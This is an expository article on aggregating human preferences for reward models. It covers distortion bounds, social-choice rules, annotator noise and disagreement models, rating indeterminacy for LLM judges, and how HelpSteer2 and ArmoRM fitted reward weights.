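The exact distortion for Nash learning is (s/2) × (1 + e^−s)/(1 − e^−s). If people choose a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, s is about 4.6 and the distortion is about 2.34, so the policy achieves at least 43% of the best attainable average utility. Gölz and colleagues impose a fixed limit on KL divergence instead of a penalty, but they prove that the guarantee for Nash learning also holds with a penalty. The benchmark is then the best policy that is no further from the starting policy than the learned policy is.

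No method can guarantee less distortion when each person makes only one comparison. The proof uses an example in which a small group places a value of 1 on one special answer and 0 on the rest, while everyone else places a tiny value on each of the other answers and 0 on the special one. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits 50–50, so the data can't identify the special answer even though it has by far the highest average utility.

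Limiting KL divergence from the starting policy can make standard training much worse, because the policy may have to choose between answers that raters seldom compared directly. In the proof by Gölz and colleagues, nearly every comparison involves a popular answer c, so the rewards of two other answers, a and b, mostly reflect how each fares against c. The starting policy almost never produces c, and the KL limit prevents training from changing that. Training then favours whichever of a and b has far lower average utility. The proof requires comparison data that look very different from the starting policy's output, and they leave open how bad the result can be when the two match.

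Nash learning has the better guarantee, but it doesn't always give the better answer. In the example with only A and B, both Nash learning and standard training choose A. If each person's less-preferred answer is worth 0, B has twice the average utility of A, which is within the guaranteed limit of about 3.01 for s = 6. When C is added, A still wins most comparisons against both B and C, so Nash learning chooses A however often C appears. Standard training switches to B, which has the higher average utility.

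### Recovering the average

Shirali and colleagues give a reason for using average utility as the benchmark. Choices depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to all of one person's rewards changes none of that person's choices. The data can't reveal such shifts, so a well-defined target must rank the answers the same way whatever the shifts are.

Averages pass this test, because a shift in one person's rewards raises every answer's average by the same amount. The rule that maximises the lowest reward fails. Suppose A is worth 2 to the larger group and 0 to the smaller, while B is worth 0 to the larger group and 6 to the smaller. The lowest value is 0 for both answers. Adding 10 to the smaller group's values makes the larger group the worst off under either answer, so A wins. Adding 10 to the larger group's values makes B win. Neither change affects which answer each group prefers.

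The proof shows that the effect of changing one set of rewards into another can depend only on the differences between them, and that these effects must be additive. Under mild conditions such as continuity, that leaves only affine combinations, which are weighted sums of the individual rewards plus a constant. An increasing function of such a sum would rank the answers identically, so the argument determines the ranking but not the exact formula. It also doesn't determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues treat equal weights per person as the natural default, but accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

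To estimate this average, developers need some information about who made each judgement. Two comparisons from the same annotator are enough for an approximate correction, because they show how much people's preferences vary. The correction applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Shirali and colleagues have every type of person judge every pair and keep only the unanimous verdicts, which gives an estimate that converges on the true average utility as the data grow. Suppose three members of a five-person panel prefer A by 2 units and two prefer B by 6. All five choose B e⁶ (about 403) times as often as all five choose A. The logarithm of that ratio, divided by five, is 1.2, which is exactly B's lead in average utility. But such a panel is unanimous only about once in 590 comparisons.

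With more than three types of people, a loss function that trains the policy directly can converge on the right result only if it ignores the split verdicts. This applies to any loss that depends on the answers only through the probabilities that the trained and starting policies give them. Developers can use all the data if they first train a reward model for each type and then average the models, but they have to train and store more models.

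The paper also tested the unanimity method on a language model with eight billion parameters and three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. Compared with standard fitting, the method raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% of test cases, and that of directly trained policies from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the simulation avoided the practical difficulty, because the researchers could draw new judgements for each pair until all three types agreed.

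### The axiomatic approach

Another way to judge a rule is to list properties that any acceptable rule should have, known as axioms, and check whether it has them. Conitzer and colleagues discussed this approach for human feedback in a 2024 position paper, and Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) applied it in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. One of their axioms is Pareto optimality, which here means that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the first must get the higher reward. They proved that standard fitting can violate this axiom when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof, but the result still holds once the value is corrected.

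This can happen when developers fit reward weights by regression. The following example adapts a construction from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026), which treats each criterion as a voter. Suppose two-thirds of the labels for every pair come from raters who always choose the more thorough answer, and one-third from raters who always choose the briefer one.

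| Answer | Thoroughness | Brevity | Fitted reward, relative to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.300 | 0.800 | 0 |
| E | 0.301 | 0.801 | −0.002 |
| F | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| G | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.87 |

E is better than D on both terms and every rater prefers it, but it gets the lower reward. The fitted weights are about −0.5 for thoroughness and −1.9 for brevity, although no rater penalised either quality.

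The fit has only two adjustable weights. Most labels favour G over F, so G's reward must be clearly higher, although G is only slightly more thorough and much less brief. A negative weight on brevity produces this gap but also raises F's reward too far above D's, which a negative weight on thoroughness corrects. D and E are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the fitting error. A developer who read these weights as measures of importance would conclude that raters dislike both qualities.

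A more flexible reward model does not remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that violations of the axiom remain possible for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. They also found conditions under which a weighted sum satisfies the axiom. These include that the compared answers differ by equal amounts, and in every direction equally often. The conditions are idealised, but they suggest that developers could reduce violations by choosing which answers to compare.

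Ge and colleagues change the rule instead. Their rule first computes each answer's Copeland score, the number of other answers it beats by majority vote. It gives first place to the highest-scoring answer that some set of weights could rank first without contradicting any unanimous preference. It then fills second place in the same way, and so on. The check for unanimous preferences is needed because Ge and colleagues proved that any rule based only on majority results can violate Pareto optimality when the final ranking must come from a weighted sum.

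The rule also satisfies pairwise majority consistency, an axiom that standard fitting can violate. If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a weighted sum can produce that ranking, the rule must return it. In the example, the rule ranks the answers G, F, E, D. Weights produce this order if thoroughness has a positive weight and brevity's weight is at least zero but less than half of thoroughness's. The raters who judged brevity decide only the order of E and D here, and everyone agrees on that order.

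The guarantee assumes that each rater's ranking follows from some set of weights. Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption and add a correction to each answer's score, keeping the total correction as small as possible. The corrections can't be applied to new answers, so a second version of the method also penalises mistakes in the weighted sum itself. On a dataset with separate labels from each annotator, its weights produced 16% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than standard fitting.

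### Average, majority, maximin or separate policies

The main alternatives give different results in the 60/40 example, and they rely on different comparisons between people.

| Rule | Choice in the example | What developers must compare between people |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | B | The size of gains and losses |
| Majority | A | Nothing |
| Maximin | Depends on how well off each group is under each answer | Levels of well-being |
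| Separate policies | A for the 60%, B for the 40% | Nothing, if an answer affects only the person who receives it |

Average utility takes account of how much each person has at stake. People who wanted the highest expected utility and had an equal chance of being anyone in the population would choose this rule. They would have to accept that a large enough benefit to some people can justify harm to others. The rule also gives raters a reason to exaggerate when developers ask them directly how strongly they feel.

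Majority rule avoids that problem by giving every person one vote, whatever the strength of their preference. With two answers, nobody can gain by voting against their own preference. Standard fitting lacks this protection, because people in the larger group could raise A's share of the comparisons from 53% to 60% by choosing A every time instead of 88% of the time. But under majority rule, a slight preference among 51% of people overrides a vital interest of the other 49%. With three or more answers, the majority may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no ranking agrees with all three votes.

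Maximin chooses the answer that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. The reasoning is that no group should have to bear a serious loss so that people who are already better off can gain more. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) applied it to language models to address the concern that standard training follows the majority and neglects minorities. The method sorts people into groups, trains a reward model for each group and maximises the lowest group reward.

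An example from Shirali and colleagues shows how much the verdict on a result depends on the rule. Three groups of equal size value short, medium and long summaries as follows.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Standard fitting favours the medium summary. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion" because the medium summary has the lowest average utility. Maximin also favours it, because it is the only summary that has some value for everyone.

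The main objection to maximin is that a very small group can decide the outcome. Suppose 99% of people value one answer at 5 and another at 1, while the remaining 1% value them at 0.9 and 1. Maximin selects the second answer, which leaves 99% of people 4 units worse off so that 1% can gain 0.1. Averaging over everyone as a single group would have selected the first. The result can therefore depend on how developers divide people into groups, and the boundaries are often unclear. As the groups get smaller, the decision may depend on one unusual rater, or on one group whose reward model is inaccurate because it had little data.

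Supporters of maximin can reply that developers should set a minimum group size and define groups by something that matters, such as a medical need. Developers can also measure well-being directly, which would answer the objection that comparisons alone don't reveal its level. These steps make the rule more defensible, but they require developers to decide in advance which groups deserve protection.

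Separate policies avoid the conflict when each person can have the answer they prefer. In the 60/40 example, giving A to the larger group and B to the smaller yields an average gain of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6 units over giving each person their less-preferred answer. Giving everyone B yields 2.4, and giving everyone A yields 1.2. A small portfolio of policies may be enough to cover most preferences. But the developers must be able to tell which group a user belongs to, and they must accept that users with different values will get different answers. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be preferable where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Separate policies also don't help when an answer affects other people, as when a user asks for help harassing someone.

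### Who counts, and by how much

The results of all these rules depend on who the raters are. In the college-admissions example, a panel with more low-income students could reverse the result under majority rule, and in the 60/40 example, standard fitting switches from A to B if the share of A's supporters falls from 60% to 56%. Choosing which raters to recruit therefore helps set the weights, even when every rater counts equally. Paid annotators may also differ from users, and an answer may affect people in neither group.

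Comparing the strength of different people's preferences with the Bradley–Terry model also requires assuming that everyone is equally careful. The model infers strength from consistency, so a person who picks the same answer 88% of the time is assigned a preference of 2 units. A tired rater who cares deeply may choose less consistently than an alert one who hardly cares, and the model will then assign the tired rater the weaker preference. Strong preferences are also difficult to tell apart. A person with a preference of 4 units chooses against it about once in 56 comparisons, and a person with a preference of 6 units about once in 400, so developers would need hundreds of judgements from each person to see the difference.

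These proofs cannot show whether real raters have stable utilities, choose by the Bradley–Terry formula or fall into a few distinct types. To find out, researchers have to ask the same people more than once and record who gave each answer. Distortion bounds also describe the worst possible population, which may differ greatly from the people who use a particular assistant.

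## What studies of human raters show about error and disagreement

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that between 1% and 48% of the labels are faulty in five public preference datasets used to train reward models, depending on the dataset. The estimates come from Cleanlab, an open-source program that searches for mislabelled data.

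| Dataset | Who judged | Labelled samples | Flagged samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

Cleanlab compares each label with the prediction of a model trained on other labels from the same dataset, and flags the sample when the model confidently predicts a different label. Because Cleanlab has no access to the correct answers, it can flag a label either because the rater made a mistake or because the rater belongs to a minority with different priorities.

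Suppose 60% of raters prefer thorough answers and 40% prefer brief ones, and a dataset holds one rater's choice for each of many similar pairs. The best prediction is always the thorough answer, so 40% of the labels conflict with it. Now suppose everyone prefers thorough answers, but four in five labels come from people clicking at random. Half of the random clicks land on the brief answer, so 40% of the labels still conflict with the prediction. A detector that uses only the labels cannot distinguish the first dataset, which contains no errors, from the second, which contains many.

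Part of the figure for HH-RLHF probably comes from something like the first case. The dataset mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so a refusal can rightly be preferred in one comparison and rejected in a similar one. For SHP, whose preferences come from Reddit votes, the estimate is close to 50%, which is what would result if a model could hardly predict the labels, whatever the reason.

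A low figure is weak evidence of quality too. GPT-4 produced the UltraFeedback ratings, and if it consistently overrated long answers, a model could learn to do the same and predict the ratings well. Cleanlab would then flag little. It would also miss the annotators who favoured a US suicide hotline if enough of them made the same mistake.

Pan and colleagues describe the flagged samples as "potentially" noisy, but their training method treats the estimate as the share of corrupted data. It sets aside that share of the samples, choosing those whose labels agree least with the labels of similar answers. On HH-RLHF this rule would discard 39% of the data. To test the method, they flipped up to 20% of the labels in three other datasets and measured how well the reward model predicted the original ones. The reward model held up well, but every flipped label was a deliberate error, so the experiment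 does not show what the method does to a label that a minority of raters would defend.

### Asking the same raters again

Repeat labels can separate lapses from lasting differences more directly. Suppose a rater answers the same yes-or-no questions twice and contradicts herself on 18% of them. If her lapses on the two occasions are independent, she lapses 10% of the time, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Two raters with identical views and the same lapse rate would also disagree on 18% of questions. If they disagree on 30%, lapses alone can't explain it, and the figures fit a lasting difference of view on about 19% of the questions.

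This calculation assumes that the rater doesn't remember her first answer and hasn't changed her view since. It also can't show whether a lasting view is correct. A rater who believes that the US hotline works everywhere will give the same label every time, so the method will count her false belief as a difference of opinion.

Annotators' written explanations can help distinguish some labelling errors from disagreement. For the VariErr dataset (2024), Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators label 500 items and explain each label. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Two months later, the same four people judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. If an annotator rejected her own label and explanation, the label counted as an error.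 If she still accepted them, it counted as a valid reading, even when her colleagues had chosen a different label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) later reanalysed the dataset.

In Chew and colleagues' model of these data, a typical annotator rejected about 7% of her own labels. This estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 2% to 21%) because it is based on four people. When the researchers instead counted every departure from the group's consensus as an error, the rate for a typical item was about 18%. Annotators departed from the consensus far more often on ambiguous items, but they generally stood by their unusual readings, and the odds that they rejected their own labels were about a third lower than on other items.

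The method relies on annotators to recognise bad reasons. This is a fair assumption for everyday sentences, which contain all the evidence an annotator needs. For medical advice, a reason can be coherent but rest on a false belief about a drug, and the annotator who wrote it may approve it again two months later. Checking such reasons requires someone who knows the facts.

### Estimating reliability from patterns of agreement

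Most datasets have neither repeat labels nor reasons. If several people labelled each item, researchers can still estimate each person's reliability from how often they agree with the others. The standard model comes from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum likelihood estimation of observer error-rates using the EM algorithm* (1979). It assumes that every item has one true label, and that each rater's probability of giving any particular label depends only on the true label.

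The calculation starts from a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote. It uses these answers to estimate every rater's error rates, then uses the error rates to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Reliable raters gain influence along the way. Suppose one rater, who is right 90% of the time, calls an answer harmful, and two others, who are right 60% of the time, call it harmless. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the answer is harmful are

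(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 4

so the model puts the probability at 80%, against the majority vote. The multiplication is valid only if the raters err independently.

In MACE, a later model by Hovy and colleagues (2013), a rater either makes an effort on an item and gives the true label, or "spams", choosing a label by personal habit regardless of the item. A rater's competence is the probability that she makes an effort. The model suits paid online work, where some people click through tasks as fast as they can.

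Both models treat principled dissent as incompetence. If a careful rater rejects the majority's view on half of all questions with two options, her estimated accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. Her labels then have no influence on any item, even where everyone agrees with her. If a rater dissents on 80% of the questions, Dawid and Skene's model treats her "harmful" label as evidence that the answer is harmless.

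*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) changes MACE so that each item has a separate true label for every subgroup of raters. In the model, a rater who makes an effort gives her own subgroup's label. If she belongs to a minority whose members regularly call certain jokes offensive, she can be rated competent for doing the same, even when most raters disagree.

To test NUTMEG against known answers, the researchers simulated 500 items with two possible labels and 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. They drew five labels per item and varied the amount of spam and the share of items on which the groups disagreed. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model, MACE and two other methods became less accurate for the minority. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels. Its estimates of each annotator's competence correlated with the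 true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE. An employer who relied on MACE might therefore dismiss good annotators for disagreeing with their colleagues.

NUTMEG was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because it had less data. With five labels per item and a 20% minority, about a third of the items have no minority label, and many others have only one. If that one label is spam, the model may infer a difference between the groups that doesn't exist. NUTMEG overestimated disagreement when the groups rarely differed, possibly in part for this reason, and underestimated it when they nearly always differed.

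The method also depends on how researchers define the groups. It assumes that everyone in a group shares one view of each item, so it treats a dissenter within a group as MACE treated the minority. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real groups vary more than this. Researchers can form groups from questionnaires or from labelling behaviour, but groups formed from behaviour will differ in their labels partly because researchers used that behaviour to separate them.

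### Testing for one truth or several

Chew and colleagues offer a framework that covers these cases and a test of which one a labelling task resembles. They begin with a single true label for each item and describe the tendency of rater i to label item j correctly on occasion t as

μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the item's true label and βⱼ is its difficulty. ρᵢ is a lasting tendency of the rater, such as marking true medical claims as false because she lacks medical knowledge. The last term, σᵢⱼₜ, covers whatever differs from one occasion to the next, such as tiredness. A curve similar to the Bradley–Terry formula converts the total into a probability.

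For tasks where people may reasonably differ, the framework replaces the shared truth μⱼ with an individual one:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

The new term, δᵢⱼ, is a lasting difference in how this rater interprets this item. One person may always consider "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another never does, and neither has made an error by their own standard. If each of them labels the sentence only once, nobody can separate δᵢⱼ from σᵢⱼₜ, because a deviation could come from a considered view or a passing mood.

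When the researchers applied the framework to VariErr and defined error as a departure from consensus, error rates varied more across items than across annotators. The error rate rises from 18% to about 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average, but only to about 23% for an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average. Sentence length and shared vocabulary explained almost nothing. Ambiguity multiplied the odds of an error by about nine, but the researchers measured ambiguity from the annotations themselves, so part of this result reflects only that people disagreed.

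The pattern reversed when error was defined as rejecting one's own label. Error rates then hardly differed between items but varied a great deal between annotators. An annotator one standard deviation above average in this tendency would reject about 21% of her own labels, and one equally far below average would reject about 2%.

The test uses all the judgements from the second round. It models the chance that a judge accepts another person's label and explanation, and divides the variation among four sources. If there is one shared truth, differences between items should be far larger than those from the other three sources. If the truth varies from person to person, the largest differences should be between labellers and between particular labeller-judge pairs, because people who interpret sentences the same way will accept each other's reasons.

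| Source of variation | Variance | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| How strict the judge is | 1.16 | 49% |
| How hard the item is to judge | 0.94 | 40% |
| Particular pairs of labeller and judge | 0.23 | 10% |
| Who wrote the label | 0.02 | 1% |

The evidence only partly supports Chew and colleagues' conclusion that VariErr is closer to individual truths. Items account for about four times as much variation as pairs, and labellers for hardly any, which doesn't match their profile for individual truths. The largest source of variation is strictness, which can differ between judges even if they have the same idea of the right answer. In four of the sixteen pairs, a person is judging her own work, so some of the variation between pairs may arise because people accept their own reasoning more readily than other people's.

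The researchers call the test evidence towards individual truths, not proof. Two raters can agree consistently because they share a bad shortcut, or because both are experts and the others are novices. The model may also be unable to separate the sources of variation when there are only a few raters.

If most of the variation comes from items, developers should spend their money on clarifying the questions and improving the instructions. If it comes from lasting differences between raters, clearer instructions won't remove it. In that case, Chew and colleagues recommend keeping the individual labels, recording information about the raters and repeating some of the questions. Similar tests on preference data would require raters to judge the same pairs of answers, preferably twice.

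### When a rater would accept either answer

A typical judge in VariErr accepted about 90% of the labels and explanations, even though annotators had often chosen different labels for the same item. Evidently, many people who give one answer would also accept another, but a form that allows only one answer doesn't record this.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines the consequences for automated judges, which are large language models (LLMs) that rate other systems' outputs in place of people. To check a judge, evaluators usually ask several people to rate each output, combine their ratings into one "gold" label, and measure how often the judge agrees with it. When comparing several judges, they choose the one that agrees most often.

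Suppose 100 people must say whether a sarcastic comment is toxic, and 60 say yes and 40 say no. They might all be convinced of their answers. But the same split could arise if 20 were convinced that the comment is toxic, while the other 80 found both answers reasonable and picked one at random. In the first case, 60 people consider "toxic" a reasonable rating, and in the second, all 100 do.

The alternative is to ask for a response set, which contains every rating that the person considers reasonable. On a yes-or-no question, the possible sets are "yes", "no" and "both". An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes how forced choices arise from such sets:

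O = F × E × θ

The vector θ gives the shares of people whose considered response set is "yes", "no" or "both". The matrix E accounts for lapses, such as overlooking a reasonable option, and F describes how people pick a single answer from their set. The result, O, gives the shares of forced answers that are "yes" and "no". The model assumes that lapses and ways of picking an answer don't differ from person to person.

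Collecting more forced choices can't recover θ. O has two shares that add up to 1, so it contains only one independent number, while θ has three shares and therefore two independent numbers. Evaluators also need to know how many people who answered "yes" would have accepted "no" too, which requires asking at least some people for every answer they would accept.

The missing information distorts the choice of judge because people and language models can break ties in different ways. Suppose people are asked whether each of 100 comments is toxic. Everyone could reasonably answer either way on every comment, but people who must choose give the author the benefit of the doubt and answer "no". Judge X outputs "both" when it can give a set and "yes" when it must choose. Judge Y outputs "no" in either format. The usual agreement score is 0% for X and 100% for Y, so evaluators pick Y. But if a platform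 wants to hold back comments that at least half of its users could reasonably call toxic, X's response sets lead to the right decision on all 100 comments and Y's on none.

In experiments with 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs, Guerdan and colleagues found that the judge chosen by the usual method performed as much as 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. The earlier version of the paper gave a maximum of 34%, based on five LLMs and one dataset of online comments. Both figures are maximums, so evaluators shouldn't expect losses that large on every task. The comparison also assumes that evaluators want to know which ratings people find reasonable. Those who only need to predict people's answers on a yes-or-no form have less reason to switch to response sets.

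A less demanding remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. On a yes-or-no question, this gives the same information as a response set. When raters compare two answers, the equivalent is a tie option, which distinguishes raters who are indifferent from raters who are evenly split between the two answers.

Majority labels create a related problem even when each rater accepts only one answer. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. In one artificial dataset, annotators split 70–30 over a group of ambiguous items, so a majority vote gives all of the items the same label. The researchers applied a standard correction that adjusts confidence to fit the majority labels, which made the model more confident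 about the items that divided the annotators. The average calibration error fell from 3.25% to 1.11% measured against the majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% measured against the real spread of opinion.

Fitting the correction to the full spread of labels reduced the error by 55–87% compared with the standard correction on four benchmarks, two of which were medical datasets with simulated annotators. Using one randomly chosen label per item worked about as well, because the minority's labels still appear in their true proportion across many items. The tests used classifiers, not reward models, but developers who check a reward model only against majority choices face the same risk. The model can look accurate while assigning near-certainty to answers that three in ten raters would reject.

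### Who the raters are and what they are asked

The choice of raters limits all these findings. VariErr's four annotators can't represent the users of a chat assistant, and HelpSteer2's raters all lived in the United States. Ivey and colleagues cite earlier work in which conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, so a panel's political balance can affect its labels. Recording raters' backgrounds reveals such differences, but a correlation with background doesn't show whether people differ in their values, experience or understanding of the question.

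The wording of the question also matters. "Is this comment toxic?" could mean that the rater is offended, that the person addressed would be, or that a moderator should remove the comment. Three raters who agree on all these points may still give different labels if each answers a different question. Chew and colleagues point to research showing that task design and item order can also affect labels, but their VariErr analysis doesn't include these influences. Some apparently lasting differences between raters may therefore disappear with a better form.

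Quick ratings may also differ from considered views. The VariErr annotators had two months between rounds and saw their colleagues' explanations before giving a final judgement. People paid to compare two long chatbot answers usually have no such opportunity. But a second judgement isn't necessarily better, because a well-written explanation can persuade people to accept a weak label.

Developers could use preference datasets to answer more of these questions at a moderate cost. A developer with 10,000 labelled pairs could choose 500 at random and have five identified raters judge each pair twice, some weeks apart, with ties allowed. These 5,000 extra judgements would show how often raters contradict themselves, how often they consistently contradict one another, and how often they have no preference. Written reasons for the pairs on which raters consistently differ would help the developer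 distinguish misunderstandings and factual errors from genuine disputes.

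## Fitting weights to imperfect labels, and testing the fit against a known objective

Reward weights fitted to imperfect labels can pass every available test and still be wrong, because the tests usually rely on similar labels. Two reward models from 2024, both since surpassed, show how developers fitted the weights and why it was hard to tell whether the fit was good.

### HelpSteer2: weights from a benchmark search

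Wang, Dong and colleagues trained reward models to predict HelpSteer2's five ratings, each from 0 to 4. They searched for the weights for these ratings that did best on RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The table shows the weights for their 70-billion-parameter model and for the larger Nemotron-4 340B. The latter come from NVIDIA's model card.

| Rated quality | 70B model | 340B model |
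|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 |

The search gave verbosity a negative weight because subtracting it helped to separate RewardBench's better answers from its worse ones. One possible reason is that the benchmark counts a refusal as the better answer to an unsafe request, and refusals tend to be short. Verbosity and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.06 in the ratings, so annotators hardly took length into account in either direction, and the negative weight shouldn't be read as a dislike of long answers. When the team trained chat models with the 70B reward model, it used only the first three weights, so the reward neither favoured complexity nor penalised length.

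The 340B model scored 92.0% on RewardBench, the highest result at the time. But the search for weights used the same prompts, so this score doesn't measure how well the weights work elsewhere. Luck is a small part of the problem. At 88% accuracy, chance alone moves a score on 2,985 prompts by about 0.6 points, and a search tends to pick settings that scored well by chance. Adjusting only five weights limits this effect. The greater concern is that the search also fits the weights to whatever the benchmark's creators counted as better. Wang, Dong and colleagues point out that RewardBench's 23 sub-categories make overfitting to any one task less likely, but variety doesn't prevent overfitting to preferences that many of the sub-categories share. A proper validation needs prompts that the search didn't use, and preferably different judges.

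### ArmoRM: weights for each prompt

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argued that fixed weights are too rigid, because safety should count for a lot when a prompt invites a harmful answer and for little when it is a request for help with mathematics. Their model, ArmoRM, scores each answer on 19 objectives drawn from eight datasets. A gating network takes the prompt, but not the answer, as input and produces 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. The team first trained the scoring layer on ratings and froze it, then trained the gating network on ten sets of preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry model.

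Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, and non-negative weights would have passed this bias on to the total. The team therefore corrected each score:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r(verbosity)

They set each λᵢ so that the corrected score was uncorrelated with verbosity on the UltraFeedback dataset. The total still penalizes verbosity, as in HelpSteer2, but the size of the penalty now depends on the prompt. The correction treats the whole link between length and quality as bias. If the longer answers in UltraFeedback were better on average, the correction removes credit they deserved.

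ArmoRM has only eight billion parameters, yet it scored 89.0 on a version of RewardBench with an extra category, close to the 89.3 of Nemotron-4 340B. The standard Bradley–Terry reward model that supplied ArmoRM's underlying network scored 83.6. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the gating network, because ArmoRM was also trained on additional ratings and the team reported no results for a version with fixed weights.

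### What replaced them

Four months after HelpSteer2, the same group at NVIDIA found that it did not need the weights. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on all five ratings and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness model scored 93.0% on RewardBench, and the five-rating model scored 92.4%. The difference is too small to prove that one rating is better than five, but the other four evidently added little that RewardBench could detect. Their best model, at 94.1%, learned first from the helpfulness ratings and then from direct comparisons, with more weight on pairs where annotators strongly preferred one answer.

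*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) leaves the trade-off to the annotators. Under its guidelines, verbosity should usually have no direct effect on their preference. Irrelevant padding counts against clarity, missing information counts against correctness, and length matters in its own right only when two answers are otherwise tied. This removes the need to search for weights, but it also hides the trade-off, because developers can no longer adjust the weight on length without collecting new comparisons. NVIDIA now marks the hosted version of its *nemotron-4-340b-reward* model as deprecated.

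### Why correlated terms leave the weights undetermined

The two HelpSteer2 models learned from the same ratings, yet helpfulness has about 80% of the weight of correctness in one and 40% in the other. The contrast matters less than it seems, because the two ratings nearly always rise and fall together. If two terms were always equal, the total would be

w₁r + w₂r = (w₁ + w₂)r

and the data could determine only the sum of the weights. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, state the corresponding requirement for a model of labelling errors, which is that no feature may be an exact combination of the others.

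Helpfulness and correctness barely meet this requirement. In an ordinary regression, their correlation of 0.943 multiplies the variance of each fitted weight by 1/(1 − 0.943²), or about 9. Developers would therefore need about nine times as much data to fit the weights as precisely as they could if the two terms were uncorrelated.

Moving weight between the two terms hardly changes the ranking of typical answers, but it matters when each of two answers is better on a different quality. For example, answer P might do exactly what the user wanted but contain some false information, while answer Q is mostly correct but misses the point of the request.

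| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Total with 0.65 and 0.80 | Total with 0.30 and 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer P | 4 | 2 | 4.20 | 2.68 |
| Answer Q | 2 | 3 | 3.70 | 2.82 |

These pairs are rare in the data, so the labels give little evidence of which ranking is right. Such pairs may become common during training, because a policy that learns to produce high totals can move towards answers that score well on one term and badly on the other. To determine the weights, developers should therefore collect labels for pairs like P and Q instead of more labels for typical answers.

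### When agreement misleads

Suppose labellers mark answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and 20% of their labels are wrong. System X is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs. It agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

System Y has learned to copy the labellers, including their mistakes, so it agrees with 100% of the labels but is right 80% of the time. A developer who chooses by agreement will pick Y, although it makes twice as many errors as X. A perfect system would agree with only 80% of these labels, so agreement above 80% is a sign that a system shares some of the labellers' errors.

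Random error does less harm than this example suggests. If every label has the same 20% chance of being wrong, and the system's errors are independent of the label errors, a system with accuracy a has an expected agreement of 0.2 + 0.6a with the labels. A five-point difference in accuracy shrinks to three points of agreement, but the better system still scores higher on a large enough test. A developer who knows the error rate can infer 90% accuracy from 74% agreement. No system can learn to copy random mistakes on new items, because they follow no pattern. System Y can exist only if the labellers' mistakes do follow a pattern, and then a larger test makes the misleading result more precise.

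Random and consistent labelling errors also affect training differently. If 20% of preference labels are flipped at random, an answer that raters would prefer 95% of the time wins 77% of the recorded comparisons. The better answer still wins most comparisons, so a flexible reward model with enough data learns the right order, although the reward gap between two answers cannot exceed ln 4, or about 1.39. If raters consistently overrate confident answers, the reward model learns to reward confidence, and more data reinforces the error.

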